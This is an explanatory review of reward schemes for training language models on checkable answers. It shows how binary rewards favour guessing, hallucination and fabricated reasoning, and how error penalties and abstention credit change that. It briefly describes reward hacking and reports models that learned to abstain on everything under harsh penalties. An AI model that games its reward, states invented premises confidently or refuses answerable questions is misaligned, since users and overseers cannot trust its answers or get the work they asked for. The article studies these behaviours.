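# Reward design for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: binary, graded and error-cost-sensitive schemes

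## Training with verifiable rewards: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, an automatic check scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the procedure as a cycle of sampling answers to many questions, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating the same questions. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where checking takes little effort and is nearly unambiguous.

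A reward scheme sets the score for each kind of answer. The usual choice is a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A confident mistake therefore gets the same score as an honest "I don't know", and a lucky guess the same score as a careful derivation. Most alternatives to the binary reward are designed to score these cases differently.

### One training step

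Suppose a patient weighing 72 kg needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram per day, in three equal doses, and the drug comes as a solution of 40 mg per millilitre. How large is each dose, in milligrams and millilitres? The daily amount is 72 × 5 = 360 mg, each dose is 360 ÷ 3 = 120 mg, and the volume is 120 ÷ 40 = 3 ml.

The model in training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and the training program draws a group of responses at random from that distribution. Suppose it draws four:

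- a sound response, with all three calculations and the answer 120 mg, 3 ml;
- a fabricated response, which asserts that 120 mg is "the standard adult dose" (an invented premise), divides by 40 and also answers 120 mg, 3 ml;
- a slip, which works out 120 mg correctly, then miscalculates the division and answers 4 ml;
- an abstention, "I don't know".

A verifier now scores each response. For this question, it could be a few lines of code that extract the two figures and compare them with a reference answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes a similar verifier for mathematics, which tidies the notation and compares answers with an algebra library, and another for code, which runs test cases. A reward of 1 means only that the verifier accepted the response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) therefore separates acceptance from correctness and points out that training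 maximises acceptance. Assume for now that the verifier accepts all correct responses and no others, and that a correct response must have both figures right. The four rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question nearly every response earns it. What matters for training is the advantage, a measure of how much better a response scored than one would expect for that question. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets the expected score from a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the group. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

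$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The update then changes the policy's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable, within limits that keep any single step small. When the reward is for the outcome alone, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. The invented "standard adult dose" therefore gets the same positive advantage as the correct multiplication in the sound response, and "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as the miscalculated volume.

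If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter training questions beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Some also change the formula, because dividing by the standard deviation has side effects; *Olmo 3* omits the division.

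Real training runs repeat this step thousands of times. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples to imitate. They ran 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step.

### How the binary reward became the default

Before RLVR, the standard way to apply reinforcement learning to a language model was to train a separate reward model on human preferences between pairs of responses, then train the language model against its scores. DeepSeekMath still used a learned reward model when it introduced GRPO. Lambert traces training with checkable answers to earlier methods such as STaR and TRICE in 2022 and 2023, which used known right answers to improve a model's written reasoning.

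*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its name. Its recipe kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which awarded a fixed positive amount for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. This stage used only on the order of ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek-R1 then reported training at scale, during which R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues based R1-Zero's accuracy reward on the final answer and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They added a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, so the total could take more than two values, but a response with an invented premise could still earn the full reward.

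They preferred simple rules because, in their experience, large-scale training led models to exploit the weaknesses of learned reward models. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score through behaviour the designers did not want. A binary reward based on exact matching has fewer weaknesses to exploit. Any richer scheme loses some of this advantage if it relies on another model's judgement.

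The binary reward remains the usual starting point. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, called it the prevalent standard. In late 2026, *Structure Over Scale* still wrote the GRPO formula with rewards of 0 or 1, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a pass-or-fail reward for software patches and tries to refine it. But the binary reward applies to fewer problems than its popularity suggests. In a set of real exam questions, Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions in other subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

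### Four faults that a score of 1 or 0 can hide

Guessing is giving an answer as if one knew it when the chance of being right is low. A model that has never encountered a stranger's birthday can still name a date, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Under a binary reward, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so guessing never earns less than abstaining.

A hallucination is a confident false statement. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none said it didn't know. A correct guess is not a hallucination. Work on training often uses the word more loosely. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence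 Targets* (2026) counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, which would include the slip in the dosage question no matter how tentatively the model had stated it.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the usual example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model that states 90% confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets sixty right is badly miscalibrated. Even a well-calibrated model can hallucinate, because one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence will be false.

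Fabricated reasoning means written steps that do not support the answer they lead to. The "standard adult dose" is an example, even though the answer that follows it is correct. The other faults concern the answer or the confidence attached to it, so someone who checks only those will miss fabricated reasoning.

Two measures of calibration recur in the experiments. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the average of (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

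Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score, but the Brier score also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60 out of 100 right has a calibration error of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. If it claimed 60% every time, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24 because right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. To bring the Brier score to zero, it would have to claim 100% confidence in the 60 right answers and 0% in the other 40.

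### The families of reward

Each family of rewards uses some piece of information that the binary reward throws away.

A ternary reward usually gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses this reward to train a small model on grade-school mathematics, with a prompt that explicitly permits "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above the confidence threshold t = λ/(1+λ). Kalai and colleagues note that one can set the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. Deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 75% credit for "I don't know", since 3/(1+3) = 0.75. Among published methods, TruthRL fixes λ at 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, while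 Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several values.

A confidence-graded reward requires the model to state its confidence q along with its answer, and depends on how well q matches the outcome. One simple version is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average of the squared term. At 90% confidence, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81.

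A process-graded reward depends on the steps of a solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores a solution by the share of its intermediate calculations that match the expected ones, and also tests weighted mixtures of this share and a binary reward for the final answer. A process-graded reward can rank two solutions in the opposite order from a binary reward. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, and gives 0.63 to good reasoning that ends in the wrong label, where a binary reward would give 0.

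Partial-credit schemes reward the parts of an answer that are right. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has a judge mark each response against a list of weighted criteria, so a response can earn some reward by meeting one criterion even if it fails the rest. A cruder method counts the words an answer shares with the reference, and results with it have been mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three reward shapes on open-domain questions, and the exact-match reward came last in all three repetitions, even when answers were scored by exact match. But when Su and colleagues rewarded word overlap on school mathematics, average accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 57.2% with a binary rule and 43.4% with no training. Their reference answers ran to dozens of words and often included explanation, so word overlap with them is probably a poor measure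 of whether the mathematics is right.

The table applies one version of each family to the four responses, with λ = 1. The stated confidence is assumed to be 0.9 for the two correct responses and 0.6 for the slip, and the abstention is treated as a stated confidence of 0.

| Response | Binary | Ternary | Confidence-graded | Process-graded | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
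| Fabricated | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Slip | 0 | −1 | −0.36 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the process-graded column gives the fabricated response and the sound one different scores. It also ranks the response with the slip above the fabricated one. Whether that is desirable depends on what one wants from the model, because the response with the slip shows better arithmetic habits but has the wrong final answer.

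### Graded and cost-sensitive are different properties

A graded reward has more than two values and depends on the model's stated confidence, the quality of its reasoning steps or the share of the answer that is right. A cost-sensitive reward penalizes an error according to the harm it would do in use. This is needed because errors differ in how much harm they do. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, an invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could do a great deal.

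A reward can be graded or cost-sensitive without being both. The binary reward is neither, and the same is true of a ternary reward with λ = 1 on every question, since a wrong acronym and a wrong dose receive the same penalty. Raising λ to 19 for questions about doses while leaving it at 1 for acronyms makes the reward cost-sensitive but still ungraded. The model should then answer a dosage question only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. This requires a separate value for abstention, because with only two values, a harsher penalty would have no effect under GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

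Partial credit by the share of correct figures is graded but not cost-sensitive. Answers of 4 ml and 30 ml both lose half a point, though 30 ml is ten times the right dose. The 4 ml answer earns half marks for partial credit and two thirds for process in the table, but a nurse who acted on it would give the patient a third more of the drug than prescribed. A designer could make the reward both graded and cost-sensitive by keeping the credit for each correct figure and subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the overdose.

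## Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

The argument that a binary reward encourages guessing needs three premises:

1. An abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer.
2. An answer has some chance p, however small, of being correct.
3. Training moves the model towards whatever earns more on average.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above 0, even for a guess at a stranger's birthday, which earns about 0.003 on average. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because answering does better than abstaining if the answer is right and no worse if it is wrong. The size of p affects only how much the model gains on average by guessing.

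A reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else also favours guessing, despite the penalty for mistakes. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1 and abstaining gets −1, so answering is ahead by 2p. More generally, if a correct answer gets a and everything else gets a lower value b, answering is ahead by (a − b)p, which is positive for every p above 0. This changes only when abstaining has its own reward value, as in a ternary reward.

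Kalai and colleagues, who ran the "PGGB" test, had already given a more general version in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It allows the model to be uncertain about how its response will be graded, and assumes only that every possible grader gives 0 to abstentions and 1 to at least one other response. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible graders, abstaining never has the highest expected score.

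The argument explains why a model would answer, but not why it would sound sure. "Possibly 3 September, though I have no real evidence" earns exactly what a flat "3 September" earns, provided that the verifier extracts the date from both. A binary reward is indifferent to the hedge, which leaves the model's tone to its earlier training and to whatever happens to accompany right answers. (Its effect on stated confidence is a separate matter, and the experiments on it come later.)

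### How the incentive reaches the model

The third premise is the least secure, because a reward can only reinforce responses the model samples. Suppose the model guesses at the birthday 16 times, the group size Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. About 96% of such groups contain no correct date, so they have no effect on training. In the remaining groups, one correct date gets an advantage of about +3.9 and every other response gets about −0.26, including any "I don't know". The reward therefore does favor long-shot guesses, but it rarely reinforces them during training.

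By contrast, when the model gets a question right half the time, any abstention gets an advantage of −1, as in the dosage example. Many developers keep only questions of middling difficulty, so most of the pressure against "I don't know" probably comes from questions that are quite reasonable to attempt. The model then has to generalize from these to questions it cannot answer, and nothing in its training has taught it to treat them differently.

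Sampling also limits how much a right-or-wrong reward can discourage abstaining, because the reward only affects responses the model produces during training. If a model never says "I don't know" to begin with, this also limits every scheme that gives credit for abstaining.

### False answers begin in pretraining

Many of the false answers that reinforcement learning fails to remove come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues show why this stage alone should produce errors. A model that generated only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones. They use this connection to show that the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. The model will therefore generate falsehoods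 where the data do not let a learner tell true from false.

Birthdays are the standard example of facts that follow no pattern. For such facts, the preprint ties the error rate to the share that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This link is based on an estimator by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a sample occur only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next observation will be something the sample did not contain. A model can't infer a birthday missing from its training data from the other birthdays it has seen.

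The bound subtracts small terms that shrink as the data and the number of possible wrong answers grow, and another term for how badly the pretrained model's probabilities match its training text. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can bring the error rate below it. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the preprint's authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical".

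OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's post about the preprint, contrasts such facts with spelling and matching brackets, which follow consistent patterns and which large models almost never get wrong. It also points out that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

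Pretraining, rather than the binary reward, is the source of the false answers. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to withhold them, but a binary reward gives the model no incentive to do so.

### What happens to "I don't know" in training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO and a binary reward to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then measured how often the models gave that reply on three sets of unanswerable questions: mathematical word problems, factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and a new set of competition problems that another model had altered to make them unanswerable.

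Refusal rates fell in every model on every set, in some cases by more than 80% in relative terms, but they were low to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined only 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The test also counted a refusal only if the final answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know", so a response that explained what was missing but boxed something else counted as a failure.

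One example shows what replaced the refusals. The original problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, given that the rest average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. After ordinary training, the model invented the condition that there were 18 numbers, which made the problem solvable. It solved the resulting equations correctly and answered 37. That answer fits the average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69. The same habit applied to a dosage question that omits body weight would produce a precise dose for an assumed weight, which may not be the patient's.

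*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same behaviour across a much wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a key detail or rest on a false premise; others have no known answer, depend on opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A smaller model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

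Two reasoning models had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their recall was lower even in mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. Raising the reasoning budget of one of them (s1.1, with 32 billion parameters) from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt but ended in a definite answer.

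Both of those models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models and did not go through RLVR themselves, so the 24% does not measure the effect of RLVR. The evidence on RLVR in *AbstentionBench* comes from Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during the stages based on imitation and human preferences, then fell after the RLVR stage. The exception was questions with missing details, where recall had already dropped sharply during imitation.

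Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give figures that separate the two kinds of training more clearly. They counted the factual questions that each model left without an answer:

| Model family | Ordinary model | After imitating reasoning | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
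| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 480 | – | 81 |

The question sets differ between families, so only comparisons within a row are valid. In both Qwen rows, imitation alone removed over 90% of the abstentions. A model trained to copy thousands of solutions that all end in an answer may well learn to end its own responses that way. Those solutions often come from a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, so the habit could originate in that reward. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy hardly changed for Qwen but rose from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3 to 34.6% for R1. A falling abstention rate can therefore accompany real improvement and does not prove worse guessing.

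Together, the studies support the prediction that training on a binary reward makes models abstain less often. They do not show that the reward is the largest cause, let alone the only one.

### Is the fault in the data or the reward?

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer 0. The reward on ordinary problems stayed the same, so an abstention there still earned 0. The table gives refusal rates on two of the unanswerable sets and accuracy on two sets of ordinary mathematics, each for training without and with the unanswerable problems.

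| Model | Refusals, altered competition problems | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

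This small change had a large effect on three of the models. The smallest model barely responded until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy fell modestly on most tests but by up to 10 points on the AMC problems, though there are only 40 of those and the scores are averages over eight runs.

The remedy works by breaking the first premise: "I don't know" is now sometimes the right answer. Let u be the probability, given everything the model can tell from the question, that it is unanswerable, and let p be the chance of getting it right if it does have an answer. Answering then earns (1 − u)p on average and abstaining earns u, so abstaining is better when

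$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If a model could not tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, u would equal the share of unanswerable problems in training. With a 1% share, the model should abstain only when p is below about 1%. With a 10% share, it should abstain only when p is below about 11%, and with a 50% share, it should abstain on every problem it is not certain of. The results fit the direction of this prediction. A 1% share had little effect, while a 50% share cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on ordinary problems from about 55% to 45%. A model that could not tell the problems apart would have lost far more accuracy, so the models were clearly recognizing many of the altered problems.

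Adding unanswerable training problems does not discourage guessing on questions that plainly have an answer, such as the year an obscure bridge opened. In the formula, u is close to 0 for these questions, so the dominance argument still applies and the reward favors guessing even if the model has only a 2% chance of being right. Unanswerable problems teach a model to notice missing information, but they give it no reason to admit that it lacks knowledge other people have. Where the cut-off does rise above zero, it depends on the mix of training questions, not on how much harm an error would do.

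Song and colleagues argue that their models learned the limits of their own knowledge, because training on mathematics raised the refusal rate on factual questions to as much as 99%. But all 1,032 factual questions in the test were unanswerable, and the tests of ordinary accuracy were all mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The result is encouraging evidence of transfer between subjects, but it doesn't show whether the models learned good judgement or blanket refusal.

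Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% were faulty, for instance because they still had an answer. In that case, the reward favours "I don't know" over a correct solution.

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, change both the data and the reward. On unanswerable questions, their 3-billion-parameter model earns reward for abstaining and also for saying what information is missing. A stock "I don't know" no longer earns the full reward, so the model gains less from refusing indiscriminately. They report that the model handled unanswerable questions nearly as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, while keeping its performance on ordinary ones. However, the extra reward applies only to questions with missing information.

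Some of the lost abstention seems to reflect habit more than inability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, with no significant rise in needless abstentions. Song and colleagues' instruction-tuned models often reached high refusal rates within the first 50 training steps, which suggests that training strengthened something they already did occasionally. If so, the data remedy may need little training for questions with missing information. For questions that are merely too hard, the reward values have to change, which TruthRL's comparison of binary and ternary rewards was designed to test.

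### The same incentive on leaderboards

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from training to evaluation in their *Nature* article. Benchmarks that report only accuracy score answers the same way a binary reward does. A developer who compares two versions of a model on such a benchmark and releases the higher-scoring one selects for guessing, even if the training reward was flawless.

OpenAI's post gives a neat illustration from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

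| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. The newer model answers about half as many questions, and 46% of its answers are correct, against 24% for o4-mini. Subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead as soon as λ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

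OpenAI argues that adding a specialized hallucination test would not solve the problem, because one such test has little influence alongside hundreds of accuracy-based ones. It says the main benchmarks must stop rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, an idea that is also relevant to training. The critique is persuasive about incentives, but it is harder to say how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from leaderboards, since developers also look at other measures before a release.

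### How far the problem persists in 2026

Developers now track wrong answers and abstentions separately, and they have made clear progress in reducing errors. In 2025, OpenAI reported that, with web browsing on, 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for the earlier reasoning model o3. Both are reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not necessarily lead to a high error rate. Browsing also helps, because the model can look up some answers it would otherwise have to guess.

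Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on several tests of the same kind. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card (the developer's report of a model's test results), it correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in a verified version of SimpleQA, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. When a request needed a tool it lacked, it avoided making up a result 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Its honesty about questions with false premises improved much less, from 76.0% to 80.0%. In June, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

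A model can know more than others and still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch of Claude Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but only 15th on its non-hallucination rate, which is based on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. For example, suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 30 right and 35 wrong and declines 35. The first makes fewer errors, but it guesses on three quarters of the questions it can't answer correctly, compared with half for the second. Which model is safer to use depends on whether the user's questions resemble the whole test or mostly its harder questions.

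In September 2026, Anthropic reported that on factual questions, without access to outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The newer model scores higher on accuracy alone but slightly lower on Anthropic's net score, which also accounts for errors.

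## Penalising wrong answers and allowing "I don't know"

A score that penalises wrong answers can be used to train a model as well as to test it. The ternary reward applies a penalty λ to each wrong answer, and the designer sets how sure the model should be before it answers by choosing λ.

### Where answering starts to pay

An answer with probability p of being correct earns 1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is

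$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

An abstention always earns 0, so answering is better when (1 + λ)p is greater than λ, or

$$p > t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The last column of the table gives the average reward for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Average reward at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
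| 9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −19 |

λ is the number of right answers that one error cancels. With λ = 9, nine right answers and one error add up to zero, so a model that is right nine times in ten gains nothing by answering.

When penalties are high, small misjudgements of confidence can lose many points. With λ = 99, an answer that is 95% likely to be right loses 4 points on average, as much as four correct answers earn. The model has to distinguish a 95% chance of being right from a 99% chance, but a single group of samples provides little evidence of the difference. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no errors.

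The threshold is the minimum confidence at which a model should answer, not its average confidence. With λ = 1, a model that follows the rule perfectly could be right on 90% of the questions it attempts, because its confidence on most of them may be far above the 50% cut-off.

### The same incentive in different numbers

Published schemes look more varied than they are. If a correct answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering is better when

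$$p > \frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves this fraction unchanged. Adding λ to each of the rewards 1, 0 and −λ and then dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This is the general form of Kalai and colleagues' equivalence between error penalties and abstention credits. Subtracting t from each reward gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, the version used in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026). With these rewards, an answer earns p − t on average.

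Other researchers give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward a for abstaining. The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, and the equivalent penalty is λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). At a = 1 the threshold is 1, so abstaining is better than giving any uncertain answer. In *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019), an early use of a ternary reward for question answering, a system that earned as much for "no answer" as for a correct answer learned to give "no answer" every time.

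These schemes have the same ideal behaviour, but they can affect training differently. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change GRPO's advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale too. Without that division, rewards of 1, 0 and −λ produce advantages 1 + λ times as large as rewards of 1, t and 0. Raising λ then also gives the task reward more weight relative to any other terms in the training objective.

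### Chow's rule and exam marking

C. K. Chow published this threshold rule in 1970 for classifiers that may reject inputs they are unsure of. The penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and zero for a correct label. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule, the classifier should give a label when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. A rejection penalty of 0.2 therefore means a threshold of 0.8, or λ = 4. The classifier only has to determine whether its probability of being right is above the threshold, so a language model could likewise follow the rule without estimating its confidence as a number.

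Chow also worked out how errors trade off against rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of this trade-off equals the rejection threshold, so each further reduction in errors requires more rejections than the last. Questions at the margin have a probability t of being answered correctly, so out of every 1 + λ of them the model would get λ right and one wrong. Avoiding one more error therefore means losing one right answer at λ = 1, nine at λ = 9 and 99 at λ = 99. This gives a check on experiments. If raising the penalty only makes a model stop answering the questions between the old threshold and the new one, the number of right answers lost per error avoided should lie between the old penalty and the new one.

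All this assumes the probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far from the true values.

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic with much smaller penalties. Until 2016, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. With λ = 1/4, the threshold is 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. The penalty removed the gain from blind guessing, but a student who could rule out one option still did better by guessing. A reward meant to keep a model from giving risky advice needs a far higher λ.

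### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) made the most systematic comparison of penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*, using a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each value of the penalty λ and kept the other settings nearly identical. One set of models, based on Qwen3-1.7B, solved puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle gave statements by five to seven characters, and the model had to work out who was a knight and who was a knave. The prompt allowed "I don't know".

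Without a penalty, the model got 84% of the puzzles right and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5% and was wrong on the other 3%. With λ = 10, more than 99% of its answers were right, but it abstained on about a third of the puzzles. With λ = 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on everything.

The other main set, based on Qwen3.5-4B, used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The figures are averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

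| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.05% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 gave the best trade-off, reducing errors by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by 0.9 points. About a quarter of that improvement came from better formatting, because responses in the wrong format count as errors and the penalty made them rarer. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 points but right answers by 19 points, or 7.6 right answers lost per error avoided. Under Chow's trade-off, this figure should be between 5 and 10. The step from λ = 2 to λ = 5 also fits, at 4.8 right answers lost per error avoided. The step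 from λ = 1 to λ = 2 doesn't, at about 9, but errors changed too little there for the ratio to mean much.

Mohamadi and colleagues chose each model's training checkpoint by its reward on the same problems they report, so the figures probably slightly overstate the models' performance. They found a similar trade-off on medical exam questions. A single model given the penalty in its prompt did not perform as well as the separate models.

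They then scored every model under every penalty to see whether one model was best under all of them. Each entry below is the share of right answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones. The figures come from a separate run with one answer per problem, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Trained with | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 2 | Errors cost 5 | Errors cost 10 |
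|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

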